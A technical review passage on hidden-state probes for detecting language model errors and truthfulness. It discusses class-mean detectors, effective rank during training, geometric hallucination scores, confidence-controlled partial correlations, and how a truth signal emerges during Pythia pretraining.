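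The choice of dataset matters even more. TruthfulQA targets confident mistakes, which are the worst case for any measure of confidence. On the other three datasets, Qwen2-7B's P(True) was close to the class-mean rule:

| Dataset | P(True) | Class-mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
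| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Cho and colleagues accept this, and claim only that class means match a trained probe, not that hidden states generally beat the output.

Some of the advantage on TruthfulQA may come from the wording of the answers. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text from a separate model. Without using the hidden states of a model answering the questions, it separated TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Cho and colleagues got only 0.54 from length alone. They also tested rephrased answers, but only added openings such as "To be precise" to the original text, which leaves any hedging in place. A text classifier trained on the same labels would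 be a fairer baseline for the probe, and by that standard GPT-2's 0.80 looks much less impressive than the best model's 0.97.

The scores also drop when the model chooses the answer. On CommonsenseQA, the class-mean detector scored 0.96 on supplied answers and 0.69 on the answers Qwen2-7B picked itself. The 0.69 is imprecise because it comes from 199 answers, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

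### What effective rank shows about training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the whole cloud across training. They fed 15,000 passages of web text to checkpoints of the OLMo and Pythia models and computed RankMe and αReQ from the last token's hidden state in the last layer. The training loss fell steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

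1. While the learning rate was warming up, the hidden states quickly collapsed onto a few axes.
2. RankMe then grew two- to threefold. During this phase, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely.
3. RankMe fell again as variance concentrated on the leading axes. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came in this phase.

Later in pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed signs of further expansion and compression, so the cycle may repeat.

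The post-training results come from Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR, which coincided with less varied solutions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO checkpoint when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256.

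Li and colleagues measured task accuracy, memorization, the quality of chat responses and success over repeated attempts, and they describe their findings as primarily correlational. They did not measure error detection, fit a probe for correctness or compute an AUROC for errors, so their study is not evidence that SFT spreads the reliability signal out or that RLVR concentrates it.

Some evidence suggests that the whole cloud of hidden states is a poor guide to the signal. Cho and colleagues estimated the cloud's dimension from the distances between neighboring states. Lower dimension was associated with better error detection, but dimension explained only 18% of the variation in AUROC. They also used a similar estimate around each answer to detect errors, which scored between 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.78–0.94 for class means on the same models.

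An ablation by Li and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Keeping only the ten axes with the most variance cut OLMo's accuracy on SciQ from 97% to 16%, while removing the top axes had little effect. RankMe and αReQ describe how variance is distributed, but the information a task needs may lie along axes with very little variance, and so may the reliability signal.

Even so, a change in RankMe during RLVR is a reason to check the class means, the spread and the old probe's AUROC at that stage. Those checks are still necessary when RankMe doesn't change, as the second row of the toy table shows.

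### Geometric scores respond to different faults

Some detectors try to avoid the need for labels by using the shape of the hidden states as an error score. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) tests three such scores on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The hidden score measures the volume spanned by the hidden states of a response's tokens. Matrix entropy applies RankMe's entropy formula across the tokens of one text instead of across many texts. The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

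The researchers wrote responses about multiplication, the years of historical events and counting words, each with one known fault. The table gives AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, pooled across the three subjects.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Response to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
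| Repeated, contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three scores are much better at detecting irrelevant responses than wrong numbers. For contradictory answers, two of them rate nearly every faulty response as safer than the correct ones. Post-training that teaches a model to stay on topic and finish its answers could therefore lower such a score's AUROC just by changing the mix of errors. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because each comes from whichever layer scored highest.

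The hidden score's AUROC for detecting the most severe wrong numbers also varied by subject, from 0.92 in multiplication to 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. Its typical value differed so much between subjects that pooling the subjects brought the AUROC down to 0.57. Yeats and colleagues fixed this by comparing each response with copies in which they had raised or lowered the number by 1, 2 or 5. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. The method requires finding the answer within the response and creating plausible alternatives, which is easy for numbers and much harder for an open-ended explanation.

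Marín argues that angles between sentence embeddings can't distinguish some errors from correct answers, because embedding models are trained to place related texts close together. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural replies to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings are similar, although only "Canberra" is correct. The test on TruthfulQA compared the direction from each question's embedding to its answer's embedding with the average direction for true answers. On held-out questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.535, which is indistinguishable from chance. The result supports the argument but doesn't prove it, and Marín presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

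The limit applies to sentence embeddings, not necessarily to a language model's hidden states. Training a language model to predict the next word rewards distinguishing Canberra from Sydney, and the probes of Cho and colleagues did separate true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The warning about benchmarks still applies, however. HaluEval's false answers come from a language model told to write them, and Marín could pick out the correct answer in 88–97% of pairs by its similarity to the question alone. When a person invented the false answers from memory, this fell to 69–78%. The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* scored 0.98 or 0.99 on HaluEval, but much of their success may come from features of the text.

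### Angles between concepts

Geometry can also predict errors without any comparison of right and wrong answers. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, start from the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions. If a question needs two concepts whose directions are close, they may interfere, and the model may fail to combine them. For a set of n concept directions a₁, …, aₙ, the measure is

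interference = the largest value, over i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over all j other than i.

The interference between two concepts is half the absolute cosine between their vectors. For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", the researchers recorded one hidden state for "author of *1984*" and another for "birth year of George Orwell", and subtracted the average for similar prompts from each. They computed the interference from these two vectors, without running the combined question. They kept only the cases in which the model could answer both parts, so that a failure on the combined question would reflect a problem with combining them.

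When Lu and colleagues grouped the two-step questions by interference, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.86. They found similar patterns in an OLMo and a Qwen model. They also used the angle between the English fact and a set of directions for the target language to predict which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. This method beat the baseline in every language tested on the Llama model but failed for Chinese on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen stores many facts directly in Chinese.

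This measure predicts which questions are hard, so it cannot be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It also covers only failures to combine concepts, so it doesn't apply when a model has never learned a fact such as George Orwell's birth year. But it could help explain why errors change between checkpoints. If RLVR lowers the interference between two concepts and the model starts to correctly answer questions that combine them, the errors have changed because of the geometry of the concepts, and the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may not have moved.

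## Removing what the model's output already reveals

A probe that predicts errors well may only be recovering the model's confidence, which the output probabilities already show. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.40, the second is more likely to be wrong. The model computes these probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe can learn to predict them from a few layers before the output. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a regression on the hidden states at individual tokens recovered much of the log-probability that the model had assigned to the text so far.

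Post-training often changes a model's confidence. If it makes confidence a worse predictor of errors, a probe that mostly measures confidence will get worse too, and its drop in accuracy will look like damage to a separate internal signal.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after subtracting what a third quantity predicts about each of them. If P is the probe's score, L is the model's loss and C is its confidence, then

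partial correlation = (r_PL − r_PC × r_LC) / √((1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_LC²)),

where r_PL is the ordinary correlation between P and L, and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose the probe's score correlates 0.5 with loss, and both correlate −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.22, less than half the original figure.

Two invented training runs show why it helps to report both numbers:

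| | Probe and loss | Confidence with each | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.22 |
| Confidence becomes a worse guide to loss | 0.29 | −0.30 | 0.22 |
| Confidence becomes a better guide to loss | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.02 |

When the model's confidence becomes less informative, the raw correlation between the probe's predictions and loss falls by 0.21, but the partial correlation, which controls for confidence, stays the same. When confidence becomes more informative, the partial correlation falls almost to zero, although the probe predicts loss as well as before. In that case, the hidden states may have lost no information, because the output now contains information that previously only the probe could recover. A drop in the partial correlation alone therefore doesn't show that training erased the signal.

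### Carmichael's measure

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applies this idea to the loss on single tokens. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model puts 0.9 on one token and that token appears, the loss is 0.11. If a token with a probability of 0.05 appears instead, the loss is 3.0. The model's highest probability is 0.9 both times, and the aim is to find out whether the hidden state helps to predict which of the two will happen. The procedure has five steps:

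1. Run the frozen model on Wikipedia articles. For each token, record the loss, the highest probability the model gave to any next token, and the norm (length) of the hidden state at one layer.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the highest probability and the norm. The residual is the actual loss minus this prediction.
3. Label a token 1 if its residual is positive, meaning that the model did worse than its confidence suggested, and 0 otherwise. Train a linear probe on the hidden state to predict the label.
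4. On held-out text, replace every quantity with its rank, and compute the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the highest probability and the norm.
5. Train a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state, and add its prediction to the controls.

The last step is the strictest in principle, because the last layer's hidden state determines all the output probabilities. If a probe on a middle layer still predicts loss after this control, it uses information that the small network could not recover from the last layer.

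The results for two base models are:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Highest probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| Highest probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |
| Highest probability, norm and last-layer prediction | 0.140 | 0.137 |

Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence (the highest probability) and the norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% in GPT-2 to 75.8%. Nearly all of this drop comes from confidence, since the norm has little effect.

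The entropy result weakens the claim that some signal remains after accounting for the model's output. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, and the highest probability is only a rough substitute for it. When the highest probability is 0.5, entropy is 0.7 if a single alternative has the other half, but 3.0 if 100 alternatives share it equally. The standard controls don't distinguish these cases, so a probe gets credit for detecting a difference already visible in the output. Adding entropy to the controls lowers Qwen's score to 0.103, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the detection floor for the standard measure.

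The last-layer control should remove at least as much as entropy does, since the last layer determines the entropy, but on Qwen it removes less. The comparison is rough, because the 0.137 comes from a separate run in which the standard controls gave 0.255, but it suggests that the small network fails to capture some of the information in the output. Widening the network from 64 to 512 units did not change the result, so the network's size is probably not the problem. Comparisons between checkpoints should control for both entropy and the last-layer prediction.

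### Is the remaining signal an artifact?

The method is partly circular because it removes confidence to build the labels and then controls for the same confidence when it scores the probe. Carmichael ran several checks for this. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the score by at most 0.017 in four models. Simple statistics of the hidden state, such as its norm or the share of active units, scored between −0.11 and 0 on GPT-2, so not every property of the activations easily predicts the labels. When Carmichael shuffled the labels before training, the probe scored 0.014 on average, compared with 0.292 for the real labels. With a nonlinear control for the highest probability and the norm, the probe still scored 0.319, so a curved relationship between confidence and loss doesn't explain the result either.

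Carmichael also trained and tested probes on C4, a large collection of web pages. In five of seven models, including two Qwen models and Mistral 7B, these probes scored slightly below zero. Probes trained on Wikipedia scored 0.15 to 0.19 on the same web text in all the models except one that had little signal to begin with. Carmichael takes the failures as evidence that the labels do not create a signal by themselves, and attributes them to noisier training text. But they also mean that a probe can score near zero because of its training text, even when the model contains a readable signal. If a probe fails after post-training, training it on different text would help show whether the signal has gone.

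### From token loss to wrong answers

Token loss needs no grading, so Carmichael can use it to follow two Pythia models through pretraining. But token loss doesn't measure correctness, so a probe trained on it may not detect wrong answers.

Carmichael tested how many errors the probe catches that confidence misses. The test on Wikipedia text counts any token with a loss above the median as an error, so half of all tokens are errors. The probe and the confidence measure each flagged the 10% of tokens they ranked as most suspect. On GPT-2, 10.8% of the errors were caught by the probe but missed by confidence. A random ranker would score 8.1%, because it would flag 10% of the errors by chance and confidence misses about four-fifths of those. The probe's gain over chance is therefore 2.7 percentage points, and it falls to 1.9 when each method flags 20% of tokens.

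Carmichael then applied the Wikipedia probes to answers from three instruction-tuned models, averaging each probe's score over the tokens of an answer. The tasks were reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), medical exam questions (MedQA) and TruthfulQA. With 20% of answers flagged, wrong answers that the probes caught but confidence missed made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all wrong answers in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and 6.6% and 4.1% in the other two. Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for these tasks and does not claim that the probes beat one.

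The probe's best result, 13.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on the medical questions, beats random ranking by roughly 3.4 points at most. Qwen got 40% of these questions wrong, so a confidence measure that flags 20% of the questions can catch at most half of the errors. A random ranker would catch a fifth of the remaining half, or 10% of all errors. The probe's gain is probably smaller, since the confidence measure will not be perfect.

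On TruthfulQA answers that were confidently wrong, the probes had AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in the three models, close to chance. Cho and colleagues' probes scored far higher on TruthfulQA, but they were trained on labeled TruthfulQA answers. A probe for token loss does not seem to detect fluent falsehoods, even if another probe on the same hidden states can.

### Adding hidden states to everything else

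A direct test on answers is to build the best error detector possible without hidden states, then add the hidden states and measure how much the detector improves. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for two cybersecurity tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its standard identifier. The response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that does not exist. The other task is multiple choice.

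The researchers trained one classifier on each of five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, token probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and compared the combined classifier's AUROC with and without it.

| Model and task | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Combined | Gain (95% interval) |
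|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 (0.0006–0.0028) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 (0.0014–0.0075) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 (0.0189–0.0389) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 (0.0447–0.0751) |

All four gains are reliably above zero, but the hidden states add least on the recall task, where they look best alone. A classifier can do well on that task by memorizing identifiers, because an invented identifier is wrong wherever it appears and the same identifiers can occur in both training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers scores 0.983, which leaves little room for improvement. Reporting only the probe's score of 0.944 would make the hidden-state signal look strong, even though it adds almost nothing to what the identifiers already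 reveal.

The gain also depends on how much the baseline includes. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and repeated samples, the gain for Qwen on multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The combined detector fell only slightly, from 0.849 to 0.825, while the baseline fell much further, to 0.568. For Llama, adding the full text of the response to the baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. The same change barely affected Qwen's gain, because Qwen's typical response was a single letter, while Llama's was nearly 900 characters long.

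This matters for comparing training stages, because training can change how much a model writes. If a post-trained model explains its answers and its base model doesn't, the baseline has more text to predict from, and the hidden states can seem to add less even if nothing inside the model has changed. Keeping the answer format the same across stages would help, or at least using a baseline that covers the full text at every stage.

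Other studies find that the advantage of hidden states is often small. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a correctness probe on the code model Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.677, while the log-probability of the generated code scored 0.703. On another code model, DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842, about the same as token entropy at 0.838. Such head-to-head comparisons can understate what a probe adds. In the cybersecurity study, Qwen's hidden states and its output baseline scored nearly the same on multiple choice, but combining them still helped.

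*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a correctness probe with features of the prompt, including the question's category. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt baseline, a difference within the noise between test folds. The paper gives a reason to expect little more than this. A model must represent its decision to refuse a question in order to carry it out, but it does not have to represent whether its answer is correct.

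Probes probably pick up more than question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, and read their hidden states early in the reasoning, before any answer appeared. Across questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty. But they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a strong design for any checkpoint that produces both right and wrong ones.

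### Does the signal depend on familiar wording?

Even a probe that beats the output may work only on text that resembles the model's training data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements while trying to keep their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured each set's average perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability. They also fitted a new probe to each altered set, so a failure can't be explained by using a probe fitted to different text.

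On the original statements compiled by Azaria and Mitchell, linear probes, nonlinear probes and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and P(True) fell fastest. The pattern held on three other datasets and in most of the ten models tested. It also held when the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the decline.

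The evidence from Haller and colleagues supports the claim that the truth signal is easier to read in familiar text, but not their stronger conclusion that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to the training data. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement, so some of the drop in probe performance may reflect damaged input. Translation hurt the probes without noticeably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, doesn't fully explain the drop. Negation didn't hurt the nonlinear probe once it was refitted. The drop also varied widely across models. It was almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and steepest in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

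The objection still applies to comparisons between checkpoints, because post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. A chat model may assign a lower probability to a bare statement than its base model does. If the probe's AUROC drops on such statements, the unfamiliar format could be the cause. Recording the perplexity of the test text at each checkpoint would show whether this is a risk.

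### Controls to run at each checkpoint

- Output baseline. Train a classifier on the highest probability, entropy, the answer's log-probability and agreement between samples, using the same labels and data splits as the probe. Report its AUROC, the probe's, and that of the two combined. The gain alone is hard to interpret, because a weak baseline inflates it.
- Shuffled labels. Refit the probe after assigning the training labels at random, and repeat this several times. The real score should be well above all the shuffled ones. This shows that the probe is not just fitting noise. It does not rule out confidence or wording as the source of the signal, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and those too.
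- Surface features. Train a classifier on the text alone. On HaluEval, *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a score based only on word overlap. For worked solutions, include length, answer format and difficulty, which *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) names as other predictors of the final result. If the researcher planted the errors, it also helps to leave one type of error out of training and test on it, as Goel and colleagues did, because altered numbers can differ in size or number of digits.
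- Token budget. Increase the number of training tokens until the score levels off. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Carmichael's probe stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 tokens for each dimension of the hidden state, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Repeated runs at the smallest budget agreed closely, so small error bars do not show that a probe had enough data.
- Nonlinear probes. Fit a small neural network alongside the linear probe, and tune both on separate validation data. If training moves information into a form that a linear probe can't read, only the linear score should fall. In Carmichael's tests, tuned networks beat linear probes by 0.01 to 0.07, and none of them restored a strong signal in a model where the linear probe had found little.

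## Following the signal through pretraining

A finished base model shows only the signal that remains at the end of pretraining. Checkpoints saved during pretraining can show when the signal appeared and whether it used to be stronger. Tracking the signal involves fitting a new probe at each checkpoint, using the same text, and plotting the probe's score against the amount of training.

### Fitting a probe at every checkpoint

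Models change fastest at the start of training, so early checkpoints should be closer together than later ones. Carmichael followed two models from Pythia, a suite of open models that EleutherAI released with their checkpoints. For each model, Carmichael used ten checkpoints between step 256 and step 143,000, most at twice the step of the one before.

Carmichael recomputed the token losses, labels and confidence controls at each checkpoint. Labels from a late checkpoint would not fit an early one, because a token that a trained model predicts easily can have a high loss early in training. The best layer to probe can also change. In the larger of the two models, it moved back and forth between layers 10 and 18, so a probe kept at layer 17 would have understated the signal for part of training.

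The number of labels can also distort the curve. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models to tell true statements from false ones. A typical pair was "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They describe a probe's error, 1 − AUROC, with the formula

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D₀ + D),

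where D is the number of labels, the floor is the error with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway from guessing to its floor. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion. D₀ was 8,200 for the small model and only 240 for the large one.

With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.53 for the small model and 0.86 for the large one. With a million labels, the small model's AUROC rises to 0.82, so its low score with 1,000 labels doesn't show that it lacks a truth signal. These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token. A probe on the last token alone levels off with fewer labels. An early checkpoint may also need many labels to reveal its signal, in which case part of a rise in AUROC during training could mean only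 that the signal became easier to learn from a few labels. Fitting the probe with several label counts at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

Easy test sets can hide growth in the signal. Wu and Wei found that a probe scored close to perfect with 32 labels on some public datasets. A noise test like Reblitz-Richardson's fragility measure might show that growth on such datasets.

### The untrained model as a baseline

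A network with random weights has learned no facts, but its hidden states still depend on the words in the input. If the wording of a dataset correlates with the labels, a probe on such a network can score above chance. The curve should therefore start at that probe's score rather than at chance.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They replaced its pretrained weights with random ones and recorded hidden states at one layer for true and false statements about which class an animal belongs to. They then trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression and a support vector machine both had an AUROC of 0.50, a small neural network had 0.52, and a probe based on the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements had 0.58. With the pretrained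 weights, all four scored 1.0.

Evidently, neither the probes nor the wording of these statements can create the signal alone. However, the control covers only one topic at one layer, and the 0.58 could be noise or a slight leak from the wording. The control is worth repeating for each new dataset.

Pretraining doesn't always produce the same kind of truth signal. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the same statements negated with "not". They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold because chance gives 0.5. Among the base models, probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on five. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently, but these models differ in both size and training data, so it is unclear which matters.

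### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model would keep track of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that tracking truth helps the model predict text because false statements tend to occur together. For example, after a sentence claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

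The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events were marked as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way in 0.090% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak support, because an event that didn't happen is not the same as a false statement. For example, an article may have accurately reported that a strike did not take place.

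A test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model gave the correct ending of a factual sentence 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones, so it behaves as though one falsehood makes another more likely.

To show how this could create a linear signal, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world. Each training sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

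Suppose the model has memorized all the correct attributes and has to predict the last one. If it ignores whether the first attribute was correct, the best it can do is to give the memorized answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the other attributes. If it checks the first attribute, it can be certain of the memorized answer in a true sequence and spread its probability evenly in a false one. With a very large number of attributes, checking saves −log₂ ρ bits of loss in a true sequence and −log₂(1 − ρ) bits in a false one. The average saving is

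−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are. Tracking truth lowers the loss unless the sequences are all true or all false, but the benefit can be very small.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalization step, which rescales the result to a fixed length. In training, the model learns to do the following:

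1. The subject "capital of France" adds the vector for its memorized answer, Paris.
2. The attribute that appears in the text subtracts its own vector. If the text says Paris, the two vectors largely cancel. If it says Rome, both remain, so the combined vector is longer after a false statement.
3. Normalization divides by the length. Suppose the vector has length 2 after a true statement and length 4 after a false one, and one of its numbers is 1 in both cases. After rescaling to length 1, that number is 0.5 or 0.25, and a linear probe can tell the two apart.

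The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its memorized answer after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the normalization step, no linear probe can separate true from false attributes when the weights have this structure.

They then trained every part of a one-layer model on sequences about 512 subjects, with 99% of the sequences true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the correct attributes and predicted them even in false sequences. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident in its memorized answers after a false attribute. Making false sequences rarer delayed the signal, as expected given its smaller benefit. The signal still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

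Small transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers learned in the same order from ordinary sentences about facts, but the researchers had paired the sentences so that each pair was either both true or both false. The experiment shows that this kind of pairing is enough to produce a truth signal, but it doesn't show that ordinary web text contains enough of it.

The mechanism also limits what the signal can detect, because it compares a statement with the answer the model has memorized, which is the one that appeared most often in training. The signal could therefore flag an answer that conflicts with what the model learned, but not an error that the model learned as fact. For example, if a model had learned that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven, it would treat "Hartford" as the false answer.

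### The truth signal during Pythia's training

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same two phases in Pythia-6.9B. Each input contained four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. At the fourth, they measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct ending and how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones. They also fitted a probe to predict from the hidden states whether the first three statements were true.

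| Training step | Correct endings | Extra entropy after a false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

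The model at step 0 has random weights, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5, but it is only 0.383. Either the measurements are imprecise or something in the setup lowers the score. The drop at step 130,000 may therefore not reflect a real change, but the overall rise is far too large to dismiss for either reason.

The two phases are much less distinct than in the toy model. The probe improved while the model was still learning most of the facts, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggest. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their explanation of why a truth signal is useful could still be right even if real models compute the signal differently. But the rise in the table supports that explanation only modestly, because a model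 has to learn some facts before it can represent which statements are true, whatever causes that representation to form.

### A signal that can fade before pretraining ends

The results for token loss are much less steady. The table shows Carmichael's controlled correlation between a probe's score and token loss for nine finished Pythia models, and the stricter version that adds the last-layer control. Attention heads are the units in each layer that work in parallel to gather information from earlier tokens.

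| Model | Layers | Heads | Controlled correlation | With last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

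All nine models were trained on the Pile, although the deduplicated model used a version with repeated documents removed. The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the 1B model is between the 410M and 1.4B models in size but scores 0.246.

A low score can still reflect some signal. In the 1.4B model, the probe beat all ten probes that Carmichael trained on shuffled labels, whose scores averaged −0.002. A tuned nonlinear probe raised the score on test text from 0.129 to 0.172, still well below the other models' scores.

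Carmichael then followed the 1B and 1.4B models through training. Both have hidden states with 2,048 numbers. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Step | Correlation, 1B | Correlation, 1.4B | Perplexity, 1B | Perplexity, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 | 1,425 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 | 139 | 136 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 0.231 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
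| 8,000 | 0.242 | 0.156 | 32.3 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.106 | 20.6 | 18.4 |

Both models had a readable signal at the first checkpoint and had lost much of it by step 16,000. The 1B model recovered by step 32,000. The 1.4B model predicted text better than the 1B model did, but its signal ended near 0.10. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger signal, though it doesn't rule one out, since the 1B model kept its signal while its perplexity fell.

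Carmichael concludes that the 1.4B model formed the signal early and that training later erased it, but the model's score had recovered to 0.214 at step 64,000. That is higher than the final score of Pythia-2.8B, which Carmichael counts as healthy, so the 1.4B model would also have counted as healthy if training had stopped there. The 1B model's score rose by 0.04 in the last 15,000 steps. The standard deviations that Carmichael reports, at most 0.017 for these checkpoints, cover only variation from the probe's random starting point, not changes between checkpoints. Most of the other Pythia models have a score for the final checkpoint only, so some of those scores may also reflect where training happened to stop.

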